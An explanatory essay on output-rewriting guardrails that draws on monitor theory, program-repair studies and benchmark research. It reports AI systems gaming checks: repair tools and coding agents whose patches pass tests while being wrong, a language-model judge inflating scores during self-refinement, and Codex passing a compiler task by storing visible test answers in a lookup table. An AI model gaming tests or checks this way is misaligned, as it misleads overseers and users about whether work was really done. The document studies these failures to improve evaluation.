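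Taleb and colleagues credit Drábik and others with another approach, which assigns a cost to each action of the monitor and looks for the correction with the lowest total cost. Taleb and colleagues object that a fixed cost per action is too rigid, since the value of a change depends on its context. The objection is even stronger for text. Deleting "not" from "do not take more than four tablets a day" reverses the instruction, but with a fixed cost per word it would count as one of the smallest possible edits.

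Their design divides the decisions among three modules. The first generates every change the monitor may make, the second discards the results that break the policy, and the third ranks the rest and picks the best. Suppose a program reads a secret file and then sends a message without first making the log entry that the policy requires. The monitor could stop the program before it sends, add the log entry, or suppress either the read or the send. All of these obey the policy, so the ranking decides among them. A guardrail could work the same way by producing several rewrites, dropping those that the checker flags, and delivering the one that keeps most of the original answer. The developer would still have to decide what "keeps most" means, but that decision would be explicit.

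*Predictability of Enforcement* (Bielova and Massacci, 2011) adds a third principle, summarised as "no surprises on bad input", to soundness and transparency. Bielova and Massacci arrived at it through an industrial case study in e-health and modelled it on continuity in calculus, where a small enough change in a continuous function's input changes its output only slightly. By analogy, a sequence that barely breaks the policy should not get a very different output from a similar sequence that the policy permits.

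The market monitor from the proof fails that standard badly. If a shopper takes one apple and pays for it, then takes two and pays for them, the monitor lets every action through. If the same shopper also browses between taking the first apple and paying for it, the monitor outputs nothing, so one extra action removes both purchases. A chatbot guardrail that replaces three good paragraphs with a refusal because of one careless phrase is unpredictable in the same way.

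### From actions to prose

Some of this carries over easily to text. The rewriting loop is sound, relative to its checker, if it returns only text that passes, including the fallback message. The loop in the AWS diagram isn't sound, because it can end by returning the best attempt with a warning. Transparency takes almost no extra work, because the loop leaves an unflagged draft unchanged. PL-Guard lacks that guarantee, since Phi-3 writes a new final answer even when the logic program has recommended keeping the draft. Holding back the whole output is usually practical for a chatbot's answer if the user can wait, though Taleb and colleagues say it may be impossible for a running program.

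But *P* in these guarantees is whatever the checker computes, so all three rewrites of the parental-leave answer satisfy soundness, including the one that makes the employee miss her deadline. If *P* instead means that the answer agrees with the staff handbook, a residual violation breaks soundness and a needless change can break transparency. Lost content still breaks neither guarantee. "Please ask HR" contradicts nothing in the handbook, and transparency did not require keeping the draft it replaced, because that draft was wrong.

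Nobody has a program that computes this second *P* for prose in general. Bielova and Massacci note that the construction behind the general theorem assumes an oracle that can tell whether the policy permits any given sequence. Ligatti and colleagues warn that a monitor may fail when the policy depends on facts hidden from it. For example, whether "the only heart surgeon in town" identifies somebody depends on facts about the town that the checker doesn't have. They also warn that a monitor can't insert what it can't produce, such as a password. Similarly, a rewriter without the staff handbook can't supply the notice period.

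Prose lacks an agreed equivalence too. An equivalence has to be transitive, meaning that if *a* matches *b* and *b* matches *c*, then *a* matches *c*. A reader might accept "about a month" for "30 days", and "four weeks" for "about a month", but not "four weeks" for "30 days". Similarity scores have the same problem, since two small differences can add up to a large one. The equivalence must also never match a text the checker passes with one it flags, yet a classifier may well pass one paraphrase and flag another. A designer can use strict equality instead, as the general theorem does, but transparency then guarantees only that the guardrail leaves unflagged text unchanged.

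Inserting words also differs from inserting actions because the added words can be false. When the cable-car monitor inserts "show ticket to driver", the passenger's ticket is shown, because in the model an inserted action happens. When a rewriter inserts "since you have worked here full-time for over a year", the employee's history doesn't change, so the text may now be false.

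## Program patches that pass every test and are still wrong

The theory of monitors does not specify what should replace a bad output. Program repair tools have chosen replacements automatically since the 2000s, and researchers have rechecked many of the patches that passed the tests to count how many were right. The share of wrong patches varies from roughly a tenth to more than nine tenths, depending on the tool, the tests and how researchers judged the patches.

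### When deleting code is enough

In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs. For two similar tools, the developers of RSRepair reported 24 of 24 and those of AE reported 54 of 105. Qi and colleagues reran the published patches on the original tests.

Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 gave a wrong output on at least one test that they had supposedly passed. The fault lay in the test harness, the software that runs the tests and reads the results. It often relied on a weak proxy, an acceptance test that looks for a sign of success without checking the output. For libtiff, a library that handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which normally means no error, so a patch could ruin the image and still pass. For the programming language PHP, the harness used the patched version of PHP to run the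 script that evaluated the patch. A bad patch could therefore crash that script, and the harness counted some of those crashes as passes.

Qi and colleagues then examined the patches that really did pass:

| Tool | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a passing patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
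| Kali (deletes only) | – | 27 | 3 |

GenProg often produced several patches for one bug. Of the 110 individual patches that passed the tests, 5 were correct. Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed the fault in each of the others. They also found that 104 of the 110 had the same effect as a single deletion, although the code often looked more complicated.

For one of the libtiff bugs, the tools passed the tests by deleting a safety check. The program checked for integer overflow, which happens when a calculation gives a number too large for the space reserved for it, but the check was badly coded and sometimes went off when nothing was wrong. The test suite included a false alarm of this kind but no case where the check was needed, so patches that removed the check passed every test. They also reopened a known security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the user's machine.

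Qi and colleagues built Kali, the last tool in the table, to find out how far a tool could get by only removing functionality. Kali takes the 500 statements it ranks as most likely to be involved in the bug. It first tries forcing each "if" condition to be always true or always false, then inserting an early "return" so that the rest of a function never runs, and finally removing statements. It had fewer than 1,700 candidates to try for each bug, compared with what appear to be tens of thousands for the older tools. Kali still matched or beat all three older tools on both passing and correct patches. For two of its three correct patches, the developers' own fix was also a deletion.

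Kali's success suggests that a program that deletes every flagged sentence would be a useful baseline for guardrails. If it passes the checker as often as an elaborate rewriter does, the rewriter's pass rate is weak evidence of its skill.

Qi and colleagues also repaired GenProg's test harness, added the tests that had exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched wrongly. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests against those too, GenProg produced no patches. The better tests rejected the wrong patches, but GenProg still couldn't build or find a correct one. A stricter checker could similarly lead a guardrail to produce fewer bad rewrites and more refusals.

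The problem occurred in Java as well as C. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) describes a manual analysis of 84 Java patches, which showed that the tools had correctly fixed only 9 bugs.

### Keeping a second set of tests back

Qi and colleagues wrote new tests aimed at particular patches. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, instead prepared two test suites for every program, one for the tool to use in making the repair and one for judging the result. They collected 998 buggy student submissions for six small C programs assigned as homework in a first programming course. The instructor wrote one suite from the assignment's requirements. A program called KLEE generated most of the other from a correct solution, with the aim of exercising every branch of the code.

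One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. A student's program gave no answer for some inputs, and GenProg repaired it using the KLEE suite. The patch removed a comparison from an earlier condition and added this rule:

```
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

The patch treats the third number as the median whenever the second is smaller than the first. That is often wrong, but only one of the six tests in the KLEE suite has a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number is the median.

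| Input | Correct answer | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 (used for the repair) | 1 | No answer | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 (held out) | 6 | No answer | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 (held out) | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 8, 6, 2 (held out) | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The student's program had passed six of the instructor's seven tests. The repaired program passed five.

In the main experiment, Smith and colleagues gave the tools the instructor's tests and held back the KLEE tests. GenProg found a passing patch for 466 of 778 buggy versions, and TrpAutoRepair (an earlier name for RSRepair) found one for 444. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the average was 68.7% for GenProg and 72.1% for TrpAutoRepair.

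Some of those programs were poor to begin with, so Smith and colleagues also compared each program before and after repair. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them. With TrpAutoRepair, the better the program was at the start, the more likely the patch was to make it worse. This is discouraging for guardrails, because a flagged answer is often mostly right and a repair could break the parts that were correct.

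Smith and colleagues gave the tools 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the instructor's test suite, and patches made with more of the suite passed more of the held-out tests. The origin of the tests also mattered. When the KLEE tests guided the repair and the instructor's tests were held out instead, the patches did much worse on the held-out tests.

Two plausible remedies had little or no benefit. GenProg can trim a patch to its essential edits, but trimmed patches did no better on held-out tests than untrimmed ones, so the smallest correction is not necessarily the safest. Smith and colleagues also ran up to 20 different patches of the same program side by side and took the most common output. This barely helped, because the patches tended to go wrong in similar ways.

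The students overfitted too. The course's grading system showed them how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not the tests themselves. Their final versions often failed KLEE tests. The difference between students and tools was not statistically significant. The students were beginners, so the comparison doesn't show how experienced programmers would have done.

### Real Java programs

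Homework programs of about 20 lines may not represent software in real use. *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects* (Motwani, Soto and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to 357 bugs from five open-source Java projects. It tested GenProg and TrpAutoRepair again, along with Par and SimFix, two tools that draw on fixes by human programmers. Par applies 12 templates for common fixes, and SimFix adapts similar code from the same project using patterns from past fixes.

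At least one tool found a patch for 106 of the bugs. Motwani and colleagues then generated a second test suite for each of these bugs, taking the expected outputs from the developers' repaired version. They kept the 71 bugs whose new suite covered the relevant code well.

| Tool | Patches that passed every independent test | Bugs where the best patch improved the program | Bugs where the best patch made it worse |
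|---|---|---|---|
| Par | 13.8% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| TrpAutoRepair | 19.5% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
| GenProg | 24.3% | 33.3% | 24.2% |
| SimFix | 46.1% | 45.8% | 16.7% |

The last two columns favor the tools because they count only the best of a tool's patches for each bug. A user who received the first patch could have gotten a worse one.

The average patch passed about 96% of the independent tests, while the unrepaired programs passed 98.3%. Both rates were high because most of the tests covered behaviour that the bug had never affected. An average over many checks can hide the same problem in rewritten text. A rewrite might agree with 19 of the 20 facts in a staff handbook and still be worse than the draft, if the draft also had 19 right and the rewrite got a more important one wrong.

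On real programs, better tests helped far less than they had on homework programs. Larger test suites led to better patches and suites that executed more of the code were associated with worse ones, but both effects were extremely small. The disagreement may be partly because Smith and colleagues used the number of tests as a stand-in for coverage, while Motwani and colleagues measured the two separately.

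A weakness of Motwani and colleagues' own tests is that they use the developers' fix as the standard. The researchers acknowledge that this favours patches that behave like that fix, but they also argue that the method never marks a correct patch as wrong. The second claim is too strong. Wu and colleagues describe another study in which 16 Java patches that people had labelled correct failed generated tests of this kind. On inspection, 10 of the patches were wrong and 6 were correct.

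People can judge a patch more reliably when the program is short enough to understand completely. QuixBugs is a benchmark of 40 classic algorithms, such as sorting, each with a bug on a single line. The journal article *A comprehensive study of automatic program repair on the QuixBugs benchmark* reports that ten tools produced 338 passing patches for 16 of the programs, and that 53.3% of the patches were manually assessed as overfitted. Ye, Martinez and colleagues (2018) explain the method in an earlier version with the same title. One researcher compared each patch with a correct version of the program and discussed the finding with a colleague. To call a patch incorrect, they had to produce an input on which the patched and correct programs gave different outputs. Even on programs this small, judging one patch took from several minutes to several hours.

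### Why a search finds wrong patches first

If a tool tries candidates in random order and stops at the first one that passes, its chance of ending up with a correct patch is

*c* / (*c* + *w*),

where *c* is the number of correct patches it could generate and *w* is the number of wrong ones that pass.

Long and Rinard (2016) measured both numbers in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They studied two of their own tools, SPR and Prophet, which make changes such as adding a condition to an "if" statement or making a line run only in certain cases. They used 69 of the 105 bugs in the GenProg benchmark, leaving out the 36 that were deliberate changes. For each bug, they created 16 search spaces by varying how many places and how many kinds of edit the tools could try.

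For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the search spaces contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, no space contained more than one, and the largest number for any bug was four. Wrong patches that passed the tests were usually hundreds of times more common than correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times. If a space contained one correct patch and 500 wrong ones that passed, a random search would find the correct one first about 0.2% of the time.

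PHP was an exception, with only tens of wrong passing patches for each correct one. Long and Rinard attribute this to PHP's test suite, which had at least ten times as many tests as that of any other program in the study.

SPR and Prophet did far better than a random search would have. Their standard search spaces contained correct patches for 19 bugs. The first patch to pass the tests was correct for 11 of these bugs with SPR and for 15 with Prophet. Both tools rank candidate patches before testing them, SPR with handwritten rules and Prophet with a statistical model of successful human patches. The test suite alone could not have singled out the correct patches, because wrong ones passed it too.

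Long and Rinard found that letting repair tools try more kinds of edit put correct patches for more bugs within reach, but the tools often found fewer correct patches. A larger space takes longer to search, and each run had a limit of 12 hours. It also contains more wrong patches that pass the tests, and any of these can end the search before the tool reaches the correct one.

Letting a model rewrite a whole answer instead of a single sentence creates a similar trade-off for a guardrail. The model can reach good answers that a small edit could not, along with many more bad answers that the checker would accept. The ratios from program repair don't carry over, because a language model doesn't work through a list of edits, and its training on a great deal of human writing and code gives it something like Prophet's ability to identify likely good repairs.

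### Agents that use language models

That sense helps, but wrong patches still get through. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied three coding agents, systems in which a language model reads code, edits it and runs tests. The agents were CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, all among the strongest of early 2025. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the rates below may not hold for current ones.

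The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that users and developers had reported in Python projects. An agent receives the report and the code as it was at the time, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the problem. Together, the three agents produced 877 passing patches.

Wang and colleagues first ran all the test files in each project and found that 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%) broke something the benchmark had not tested. They then built a tool, PatchDiff, to look for differences between each patch and the developers' fix. PatchDiff finds functions that both patches affect and prompts a language model, GPT-4o mini, to write a test that one patch passes and the other fails. It runs each test 20 times per patch and counts it only if one patch passes every time and the other fails at least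 once, which removes most differences due to chance.

PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Wu and colleagues calculate that only 45 of these were among the 68 that had failed the wider tests, so each method caught patches the other missed.

One of the wrong patches came from CodeStory and concerned SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy refuses to create a point with imaginary coordinates. When a user turned off automatic evaluation, it also refused ordinary points such as (1, 2), because the function that extracts the imaginary part then returned an unevaluated expression, which Python counted as "true". In simplified form, the two repairs were:

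```
Buggy code:         if imaginary_part(coordinate): raise an error
Developers' fix:    if imaginary_part(coordinate) is not zero: raise an error
CodeStory's patch:  if evaluation is on:
                        if imaginary_part(coordinate): raise an error
```

CodeStory's patch skips the check when evaluation is off. The point (1, 2) is now accepted, but so is a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the check was meant to reject. The older tools made the same kind of mistake in libtiff, where they stopped a false error by removing the check that raised it.

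A patch that differs from the developers' fix isn't necessarily wrong, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Eleven of the incorrect patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else, which Yu and colleagues call regression introduction. Six fixed it for only some inputs, which they call incomplete fixing. The other five made irrelevant changes or contained plain coding errors.

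The agents also made extra changes more often than they left changes out. In 21 of the 77 cases, the difference came from a change that the developers had not made, and in 4 it came from a change that the agent had left out. Some of the extra changes handled unusual inputs and may have been improvements.

Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the 877 passing patches were incorrect. They extended the sample's results to all 260 patches and added those that only the wider tests caught. If all the uncertain patches were also incorrect, the same calculation would give about 31%. Neither figure includes any incorrect patches among the 594 that both methods cleared.

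The differences could also affect which agent looks best. By the benchmark's count, Learn-by-interact solved 60.2% of the tasks and OpenHands solved 53.0%. Excluding every patch that PatchDiff flagged reduces the gap from 7.2 percentage points to 2.2. Pass rates could similarly mislead a company that is comparing two guardrails.

Wu and colleagues report similar results on TDD-Bench Verified, a set of 449 tasks drawn from SWE-bench Verified. A program generated the tests used to accept patches. Among the first-attempt patches that passed, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (21.8%) and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o (33.0%) failed held-out tests. Wu and colleagues also describe another study, in which a strengthened version of the SWE-bench Verified tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, although new tests can also be faulty.

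### What a human reviewer can settle

The 51 uncertain patches make up two thirds of the sample, and more testing would not necessarily show whether they are correct, because someone must first decide what the program is supposed to do. A generated test may use an input for which nobody specified the right result, or detect a side effect of the developers' fix that was not requested in the problem report.

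Reviewers from outside a project often disagree about whether a patch is correct. Wu and colleagues describe a study by Le and others in which 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five judging each patch independently. All five agreed on 118 patches, and at least one dissented on the other 71. None of the developers maintained the patched software. A project's maintainers can judge better because they know which behaviour their users rely on, even where no document or test records it.

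The question reviewers are asked also matters. Qi and colleagues recall an earlier experiment in which developers answered maintenance questions about GenProg's patches as accurately as for human-written patches, and with less effort. But the patches were wrong, and the published results don't show whether any developers noticed. Code that has lost a feature can be very easy to maintain. Similarly, reviewers who rate a chatbot's rewritten answers for clarity and tone may well prefer a short, polite answer that leaves out what the user asked for.

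## What retrying and feedback do to the share of wrong repairs

A reviewer sees only the repair the guardrail delivered, which may have been its fifth attempt. With more attempts, more answers pass the check, and usually a larger share of the passing answers is wrong, even if the checker stays the same.

### Independent retries

The simplest case is discarding and retrying, where the model gets no feedback. For a particular request, let *p* be the chance that a draft is good, *s* the chance that the checker passes a good draft, and *f* the chance that it passes a bad one. A draft is good and passes with probability *ps*. It is bad and passes with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The share of bad drafts among those that pass is therefore

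*b* = (1 − *p*)*f* / ((1 − *p*)*f* + *ps*).

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. Let *q* = (1 − *p*)*f* + *ps* be the chance that any one draft passes. The application reaches attempt *k* only if the first *k* − 1 drafts failed, which has probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ⁻¹. So it delivers a bad draft on attempt *k* with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ⁻¹(1 − *p*)*f*, and any draft with probability (1 − *q*)ᵏ⁻¹*q*. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels (1 − *q*)ᵏ⁻¹ and leaves *b* for every attempt. Retrying therefore makes the user more likely to get an answer without changing the chance that a delivered answer is good. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same formula for a checker that passes every good answer, and shows that the bad share grows as the model gets weaker.

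That result is for a single request. Over a mixture of easy and hard requests, retrying can raise the share of passing answers that are bad. In an invented example of 1,000 requests, half are easy (*p* = 0.5) and half are hard (*p* = 0.05), with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 for both. A passing answer has a 10% chance of being bad if the request is easy and a 68% chance if it is hard.

| Attempt | Answers delivered | Of these, bad | Bad share on this attempt | Bad share so far |
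|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | 73 | 23% | 22.7% |
| 2 | 185 | 53 | 29% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 114 | 41 | 36% | 27.0% |
| 4 | 76 | 33 | 44% | 28.8% |
| 5 | 54 | 28 | 51% | 30.4% |

Most of the easy requests get an answer in the first two attempts, so the later attempts go mainly to hard ones. More than half of the answers delivered on the fifth attempt are bad. With unlimited attempts, the share of bad answers across all attempts would reach 38.9%.

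Real tasks can vary just as much in difficulty. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

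Retrying doesn't necessarily raise the share of wrong answers among those that pass. If a checker misses all errors on one topic, wrong answers on that topic pass at the first attempt, and a smaller share of the answers that pass later may be wrong.

### How many attempts are worth making

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested whether a weak model could match a strong one by retrying until its program passed a check. The tasks were short Python problems from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the benchmarks' original tests as the check and much larger sets of hidden tests to judge whether passing programs were correct.

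Among programs that passed the check, those from weaker models were more often wrong, which limits what retrying can achieve. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing program, the weak model can't catch up, however many attempts it makes. Several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which the checker is a language model. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and also judged them. When Zhou picked the program the judge preferred from each set of 16, instead of a random one, the judge's approval rate rose from about 47% to 88%, but the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

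Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best limit on the number of attempts. They counted a correct program as a gain of 1, a wrong program that passed as a loss of *c*, and no program as 0. They did not count computing time. With *c* = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. With a high enough *c*, the best limit was zero, meaning it would be better not to use the model at all.

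By the same rule, an attempt in the invented example is worth making only if its bad share is below 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the harm a bad answer does divided by the good a good one does. If *c* is 1, the limit is 50%, and the guardrail should stop after four attempts. If *c* is 2, the limit is 33%, and it should stop after two. If *c* is 4, the limit is 20%, and even the first attempt is not worth making.

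The example is plausible. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a similar model, with two levels of difficulty, to Llama 3.1 8B, which was right on 87% of attempts at easy tasks and 13% at hard ones. A quarter of its wrong programs passed the tests. Putting these values into the calculation above gives a bad share of 16% after one attempt and 27% after up to five. The rise was dramatic for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradual for the Code Llama models, a difference the researchers could not explain.

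### A stricter checker or a stronger writer

Rearranging the formula gives the ratio of bad to good among the answers that pass:

bad / good = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*f*/*s*).

Independent retries change neither factor. To improve the ratio, a developer needs a better writer, which raises *p*, or a checker with a lower *f*/*s*.

Many checkers give a score, and the developer chooses the pass mark. A higher mark lowers *f*, but it also lowers *s*, so good drafts fail more often and the application needs more attempts. Suppose a stricter mark in the invented example reduces *f* from 0.1 to 0.01 and *s* from 0.9 to 0.3. For hard requests, the bad share falls from 68% to 39%, while the average number of attempts rises from 7 to 41.

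Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, showed that the accuracy of retrying on a given question depends only on *p* and the checker's ROC curve, a graph of *s* against *f* for every possible pass mark. With a very strict mark and unlimited attempts, the limit on accuracy normally depends on how steep the curve is near its origin, where only the highest-scoring drafts pass. With a lenient mark and few attempts, accuracy depends on the opposite end of the curve. Two checkers can therefore give the same accuracy after a few attempts and very different accuracy after many, as Dorner and colleagues observed with real models on school mathematics. A trial with two attempts per request would not reliably show which checker is better with 50.

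A stronger writer raises *p*, but it can also raise *f*, the share of wrong programs that pass. On HumanEval, Iyengar found that the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but they measured *b*, the share of passing programs that are wrong, and found it was lower for stronger models. Both findings can be true because GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs than Vicuna-7B, even though the tests catch a smaller share of them.

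So a company that upgrades its rewriter needs to measure *f* again. If the checker gives scores, adjusting the pass mark may be enough, but a suite of pass-or-fail tests has no mark to adjust. Iyengar compared a large and a small Llama model using 19 scoring models. At a fixed mark, the large model's wrong answers passed more often than the small model's with 16 of the 19. When Iyengar set a separate mark for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the large model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9.

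### When the writer and the judge share a history

Feedback gives the rewriter the reason the last answer failed the check, so the attempts are no longer independent. That information may help it fix the problem, which raises *p*, but may also help it produce a bad answer that passes, which raises *f*. The bad share falls only if the first effect outweighs the second.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. In each of five rounds, a language model acting as the judge gave each essay written feedback and scores from 1 to 10. The same model, with a different prompt, then acted as the author and revised the essay. Both roles received a rubric covering conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, along with an overall score. Pan and colleagues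 ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and again with GPT-4.

They compared this "online" judge's scores with two other sets. The first came from 23 people with a background in the humanities, who used the same rubric. Three of them scored each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay. The second came from an "offline" judge, the same model with the same rubric but no access to earlier drafts or feedback. Its scores did not affect the revisions.

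With GPT-3.5, the online judge, the offline judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The online judge then scored the revisions much higher than the humans did, and its scores stayed high in the last round, when the human scores fell. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones, so a general leniency towards machine-written essays can't explain the gap. Seeing the history of revisions seems to have raised the online judge's scores.

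Pan and colleagues varied how much of that history each role could see. The author and the judge each saw either one or three previous rounds, which made four combinations and 92 series of essays per model. When both saw the same number of rounds, the online judge's scores rose clearly above the human ones, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of context can't explain this, because a pair that saw one and three rounds had more context in total than a pair that saw one each. But with only 23 essays in each combination, a smaller gap could have gone undetected.

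The gap also depended on what the judge scored. With GPT-3.5, both the online judge's scores and the human scores kept rising for grammar and punctuation. On depth, details and style, the human scores levelled off after one round or fell later. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge relied on the same misleading signs of quality because they were the same model. They did not test this by pairing different models.

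With GPT-4, the online judge still gave higher scores than the human raters, but the human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. Both models are old, and the study measured scores rather than pass-or-fail verdicts. But if a judge gives higher scores to essays of the same quality, more bad essays will clear any fixed pass mark, which raises *f*.

The results are a reason to run a guardrail's checker without showing it the conversation that produced the rewrite. The basic rewriting loop already does this by giving its checker only the question and the current answer. A developer who puts drafting, criticism and revision into one long conversation loses that protection.

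### Training and selection on the judge's verdicts

Training a rewriter on the checker's verdicts puts more pressure on it to pass the check than a few rounds of feedback do. Zhou had a model answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on its preferences. After one round, the original judge passed 91% of the wrong answers, up from 65%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. This inflation did not occur in a comparison run where Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval.

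Judges from other model families, which had played no part in the training, also approved the new wrong answers more often, so a second checker from a different company would have caught only some of them. Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by preventing the model from working through the problems. When the model could work through them, judge approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 percentage points, partly because there were fewer wrong answers to approve.

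In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) used selection without training. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs per round for 12 rounds, and the two best from each round became the starting point for the next. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8.

One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed hidden tests. They typically merged the intervals 1–2 and 3–4, which don't touch, into 1–4. The judge cited the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score. This problem was there from the first round, so feedback did not create it, but 12 rounds did not remove it.

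Further rounds did help on a second task, reading durations such as "2 hours". There, 37 and 41 programs also scored high but failed a hidden test, but by the last round all the programs were correct. The other two tasks showed no such gap because the model wrote correct programs from the start. So a loop can correct some errors and preserve others, and one could not tell from Gozel's visible scores which was happening.

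### Refining code against generated tests

Test results are more precise than a judge's comments, but they can mislead a rewriter in the same way. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on 449 Python tasks, and Wu and colleagues cite its first-attempt results. For each task, a language model wrote a patch and a test based on the problem report. If the patch failed the test, the model was given both, along with the test logs, and revised one or the other for up to 15 rounds. The hidden tests came from each project's developers.

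| Model | Stage | Patches that passed the generated test | Correct by the hidden tests | Wrong | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First attempt | 229 | 179 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After refinement | 251 | 187 | 64 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | First attempt | 176 | 118 | 58 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | After refinement | 198 | 127 | 71 | 35.9% |

After refinement, more patches passed, and a larger share of those that passed were wrong. The share rose only slightly because most passing patches had already passed before refinement. Claude and GPT-4o each had 22 patches that passed only after refinement, and 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's were wrong.

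One of the tasks concerned Django, a toolkit for building websites. A page displayed stored data in Python's notation, with single quotation marks, instead of JSON, which uses double ones. The generated test had one example, and the first patch failed it. The refined patch converted the data to JSON and showed a blank placeholder if the conversion failed. It passed the generated test but failed the hidden tests, which included data that can't be converted and that the page should still display in its original form.

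These figures don't prove that feedback raised *f*. Refinement began only after the first patch had failed, so it dealt with harder tasks. Independent retries would have too, but Ahmed and colleagues did not run any for comparison. When they hid the test and told the model only whether its patch had passed, fewer patches passed, but between 57% and 72% of those that did were still wrong.

Refinement also produced more correct patches, 8 for Claude and 9 for GPT-4o. A developer who would otherwise block every failing patch can count all of these as gains and weigh them against the 14 and 13 wrong ones. Claude's net gain falls to 5 if the developer would otherwise deliver the first patch, because one of the 8 was already correct before refinement and refinement broke 2 other correct patches.

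Better tests helped much more than hiding the tests. When Ahmed and colleagues gave the models the developers' own tests, only 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke something else. Developers rarely have such tests before someone has solved the problem.

### Agents that build whole programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between visible and hidden tests on much larger jobs. Its 30 tasks range from a program of about 1,500 lines that reads JSON files to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The coding agent receives a full specification and visible tests, most of which check one feature each. The hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query.

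Nearly all the agents had near-perfect visible scores, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's hidden scores were 43 to 48 percentage points lower than its visible scores. The worst gaps were on the largest tasks. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but all had some gap.

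Giving the agents more rounds did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but raised it by 25 points on a task to build a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions.

Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a sign that the agents exploited the visible tests. That probably overstates the exploitation, because a program with ordinary bugs is also more likely to fail a test that combines features. If three features each work 90% of the time, independently, a test that needs all three will pass only 73% of the time. On several tasks, the gap barely changed when the agents could see combined tests, which also suggests that some of those programs were difficult to write.

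### Accidental overfitting and special-casing

The most common failures in SpecBench look accidental. One database program had separate code for each feature, and each piece passed its own test, but the grouping code couldn't find columns from a joined table. The program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had built what the visible tests checked and neglected how the parts fit together, but none of the code was written specifically to trick the tests.

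Special-casing is different because the program recognises the tests and returns stored answers. On the compiler task, the agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" only looked up answers in that table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program that managed the run discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

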